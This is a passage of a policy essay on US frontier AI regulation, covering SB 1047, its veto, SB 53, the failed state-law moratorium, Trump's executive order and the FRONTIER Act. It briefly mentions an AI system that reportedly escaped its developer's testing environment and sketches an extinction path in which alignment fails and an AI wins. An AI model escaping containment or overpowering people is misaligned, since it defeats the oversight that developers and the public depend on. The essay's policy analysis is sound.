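Kraus's questions can also be used to work out how low a sceptic's estimates would have to be. Suppose extinction requires alignment to fail, the AI to win and society to respond too late. Someone who gives each step a 20 percent chance, assuming the steps before it have happened, arrives at a 0.8 percent chance of extinction, or 64 million expected deaths. To reach one in a million, that person would have to give each step a 1 percent chance. Few people could defend such confidence on questions that Kraus calls unsettled, and Kraus does not try. He concludes that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

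Graves's case against longtermism holds up better than his claim that the risks are very unlikely. He was right to distrust calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. But he needed a separate reason to think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, and the evidence of 2026 makes that harder to believe than it was in 2023.

Graves does not appear to have returned to the subject since. As of late October 2026, the latest articles on his Foundation for American Innovation profile were about other topics, including congressional procedure and pest control.

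## State AI laws, SB 1047 and the division among conservatives

Two months after Politico printed Graves's remarks, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill about the kind of danger that Graves thought people took too seriously. It would have required the developers of the largest AI models to guard against mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure, and models that commit serious crimes with little human supervision. Free-market groups and the Heritage Foundation both opposed the bill, but they disagreed a year later when Congress considered stopping the states from enforcing most of their AI laws.

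### How SB 1047 would have worked

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered any model made by training one of these further, if the further training took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar amounts that kept small companies out.

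The duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little oversight in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Other grave harms of similar severity also counted.

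Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol and publish a redacted copy. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess it and keep records that would let others repeat the tests. The developer could not release a model that posed "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill did not require any particular test, and developers did not need the state's permission to train or release a model.

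From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the state attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or the failure of important controls. An incident would have counted if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

The attorney general could have sought a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. On a $100 million training run, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million. They would have applied only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A company that only wrote a poor protocol would not have faced a penalty, but the attorney general could still have asked a court for an order against it.

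Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Democratic politicians Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren among the opponents of SB 1047. Anthropic gave the amended bill measured support, and Yoshua Bengio called it "a bare minimum for effective regulation". The most serious complaint concerned open models, which anyone can download and modify. *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (International Center for Law & Economics, June 2024) warned that the bill would phase out open models near the frontier and so hinder safety research that depends on them.

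Amendments addressed part of this complaint. The final text required a shutdown capability only for models the developer controlled, so downloaded copies did not need a remote switch. But a developer still had to take reasonable care that modified copies would not cause critical harm, which is hard to do once the copies are on other people's computers.

### The veto and SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it selected models by size and cost instead of by risk. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

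The first objection is an argument for a wider law, since covering small models would have meant regulating many more companies. The second is stronger as a general point about regulation than as an objection to this bill, because a model's ability to help design a pathogen does not depend on whether most customers use it to write emails. Newsom did not take the light-touch position either, since he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted."

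Newsom then convened the working group that produced the California report on frontier AI policy. Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that drew on the report. Before passing SB 53, legislators dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

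| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Same computing threshold, with the main duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with a duty of reasonable care against critical harm | Published and followed by the developer, which chooses its own standards |
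| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million |

SB 53 also narrowed the definition of an incident. The theft of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so California may not learn of a theft until it is too late to do much. SB 1047 would have required a report within three days.

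### The two bills and Graves's 2023 test

Graves has made no known statement on SB 1047, SB 53 or the preemption of state AI laws. His advice to the Senate to prefer narrow rules in well-understood areas gives some basis for inferring his view of the bills, but he may have weighed them differently.

SB 1047 was narrow. It would have applied to a handful of rich companies and, apart from the clause on other grave harms, to a short list of disasters. Its parts differ in how well legislators understand the problems they address. Protecting a model from thieves is ordinary cybersecurity, and whistleblower protection has a long history in employment law, so legislators can write sensible rules on both without knowing what the next model will be able to do. The same is probably true of incident reporting, since regulators have used it in other industries for decades.

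The duty of reasonable care would probably have failed. It required developers to use early-stage tests to estimate the chance of disasters that had never happened, leaving courts to decide afterwards what a careful company would have done. Lofgren made this objection, saying the bill rested on "underdeveloped science". The audits had a similar weakness, because an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its protocol without knowing whether the protocol was any good.

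SB 53 fits Graves's rule better, because it mostly requires developers to disclose what they already do and lets them choose the standards. A strict reader of the rule could still reject the bill, however modest its duties, by arguing that catastrophic risk is not a well-understood area. The rule doesn't address whether a state should act when Congress has not, since Graves was advising senators about federal law.

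### What FAI published

FAI's podcast, The Dynamist, discussed SB 1047 with two opponents of the bill in May 2024, in *California Comes for AI w/ Brian Chau & Dean Ball* (2024). Chau ran Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group campaigning against the bill. Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, had attacked it the week it was introduced. He wrote in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI* that it would presume any AI project dangerous until shown to be safe and would "effectively outlaw" new open models, perhaps across the whole country. He and Chau also helped draft a federal bill to override such laws, and Chau announced it in From the New World's *Making SB 1047 Illegal*.

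Eight days after the podcast, FAI published an unsigned post, *California’s Push to Regulate AI Goes too Far* (2024). Its author was less hostile than Ball and thought that a bill limited to testing and reporting, for the largest models and the worst risks, would be "perfectly sensible". But the author objected that the draft covered any model of "similar" ability, however small, asked developers to certify that a model was safe before they had trained it, and set a requirement for shutting down copies that no open model could meet.

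By August, legislators had removed or softened all of these. The changes did not resolve another objection, that developers should not be held responsible for what other people do with their models. The author compared the bill to blaming Microsoft for the attacks by MafiaBoy, a 15-year-old who used a personal computer to knock Yahoo, eBay and Amazon offline in 2000. The comparison works for routine misuse but is weaker for a model that gives a criminal expertise he could not otherwise get, because MafiaBoy's computer did not teach him how to attack anyone. The final bill partly reflected this difference by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. The author praised the whistleblower protections and concluded that the best parts of the bill would be better coming from Congress.

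After the veto, Samuel Hammond joined Ball, by then a non-resident fellow at FAI, for a second episode, *Gov. Newsom Vetoes Controversial AI Bill w/ Dean Ball & Sam Hammond* (2024). The published description presents the fight over the bill as a contest between factions and attributes no position to Hammond. The unsigned post does not name him, so neither text is good evidence of what he thought.

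Ball proposed an alternative, private governance of frontier AI, in a 2025 paper. Government would license private bodies to set safety standards and certify the developers that met them. Joining would be voluntary, but certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection answers the MafiaBoy objection, and private bodies could revise their standards faster than a legislature could. But they might compete for developers' business by lowering those standards, so the scheme depends heavily on whether the government would withdraw a lax body's licence. Ball thanks Graves in the paper, which suggests that Graves had some contact with the work but doesn't show that he agreed with it.

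FAI's newest project on AI law focuses on the courts. *FAI Launches Frontier Legal Defense Program* (2026) announces a rapid-response legal team to oppose concentrated power, "incumbent rent-seeking" and government overreach in AI. Tim Hwang, FAI's general counsel, leads the program. He had already supported Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), filed with help from Sam Roland, he argued that the company was likely to win.

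The launch statement lists copyright, data centres and government control of AI labs as examples of the coming fights, and does not mention state safety laws. Hwang speaks of a transition to "a post-AGI world", one where AI matches people at most mental work, and wants lawyers who know the companies' own safety policies as well as they know legal doctrine. The project therefore does not seem to be plain accelerationism. Someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful may, for that reason, fear what a government would do with control of it.

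### The moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. According to the Institute for Law & AI, supporters then tried to save it in the Senate by renaming it a "temporary pause", cutting it to five years, exempting general laws that aren't specific to AI, and tying it to new federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The count exaggerates the opposition, since Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it had clearly lost.

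Accelerationists made a good argument that the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for people who never voted for its legislators, because a company trains one model for the whole country. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, added in *ATR Backs Senate Commerce's A.I. Moratorium* that no company could comply with 50 different laws, and pointed to thousands of state proposals. Most proposals never become law, so that number overstates the burden. The accelerationists' argument is also much stronger for rules on how companies build models than for rules on how a local school or employer uses them.

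Populists replied that the states were the only governments doing anything. Cochrane, writing for the Heritage Foundation, argued that Congress would be sidelining the states just as AI began to upend American society. But a year earlier, Heritage's *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024) had opposed SB 1047, arguing that compliance costs would keep challengers out and entrench the largest companies. Populists can consistently oppose both the California bill and the moratorium if their main worry is the power of Big Tech.

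For safety-minded conservatives, the best objection to the moratorium was that it would have replaced state rules "with nothing", in the words of the Institute for Law & AI. If a catastrophe is possible within ten years, a ten-year ban without a federal standard is a gamble that none will occur or that Congress will act in time. But an engineered pathogen would cross state borders, so these conservatives have less reason than the populists to defend state power for its own sake. They can accept preemption in exchange for a strong enough federal law.

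### The executive order

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In November 2025 he said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and in December he signed an order calling for a "minimally burdensome" one, as WLF (2026) recounts. The order directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold broadband money from states with those laws, a tactic that had just failed in the Senate.

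A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. The task force had to persuade judges that a law conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, and there was no federal AI statute for SB 53 to conflict with. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, also said that an executive order cannot override state law, so conservatives were still divided, as they had been in July. Accelerationists could answer that Congress had left them little choice, and that even the threat of a lawsuit might make state legislators more careful.

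Free-market groups appealed to Congress again in January 2026 in Americans for Prosperity's *Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026). The signers included the technology trade group NetChoice and several think tanks that normally defend the states against the federal government, including the Goldwater Institute and the Mackinac Center.

### The Obernolte–Trahan bill

By the summer, the dispute had moved from whether Congress should override the states to what it should offer in return. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years. It combined rules for frontier models with provisions on cybersecurity, education, research and the workforce. States were still legislating, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI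 Goes Federal* notes that a frontier safety bill had just passed in Illinois.

Industry, labour and civil society groups all objected to the bipartisan AI bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). One safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

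On 23 July the sponsors introduced the frontier rules separately, as the FRONTIER Act. It would require model cards (public descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers. It would also set a single national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risk. It is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it requires the outside audits that California dropped.

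Two of the Republican sponsors defended the FRONTIER Act on different grounds in the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin of Florida stressed that it would cover only a handful of companies, identified by their spending on AI research, and would spare startups "unnecessary federal red tape". Erin Houchin of Indiana pointed to an advanced AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, and argued that such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". Franklin's reasons could appeal to moderate accelerationists and Houchin's to safety-minded conservatives, and this combined appeal may be the bill's best chance of Republican support.

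The FRONTIER Act is also close to what FAI's unsigned 2024 post asked for, which was testing and reporting for the largest models under federal law. The post and Ball's paper place some of FAI's published work between the accelerationists and the safety-minded conservatives, since both texts express distrust of broad mandates but accept that dangerous capabilities may be coming. Neither text is evidence that FAI or Graves supports the Act.

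The bill, H.R. 9925, had not become law by mid-September 2026. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. One of them, probably the FRONTIER Act, would require advanced AI developers to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits. In *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*, St. George (2026) expected no vote on AI regulation soon. If H.R. 9925 does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
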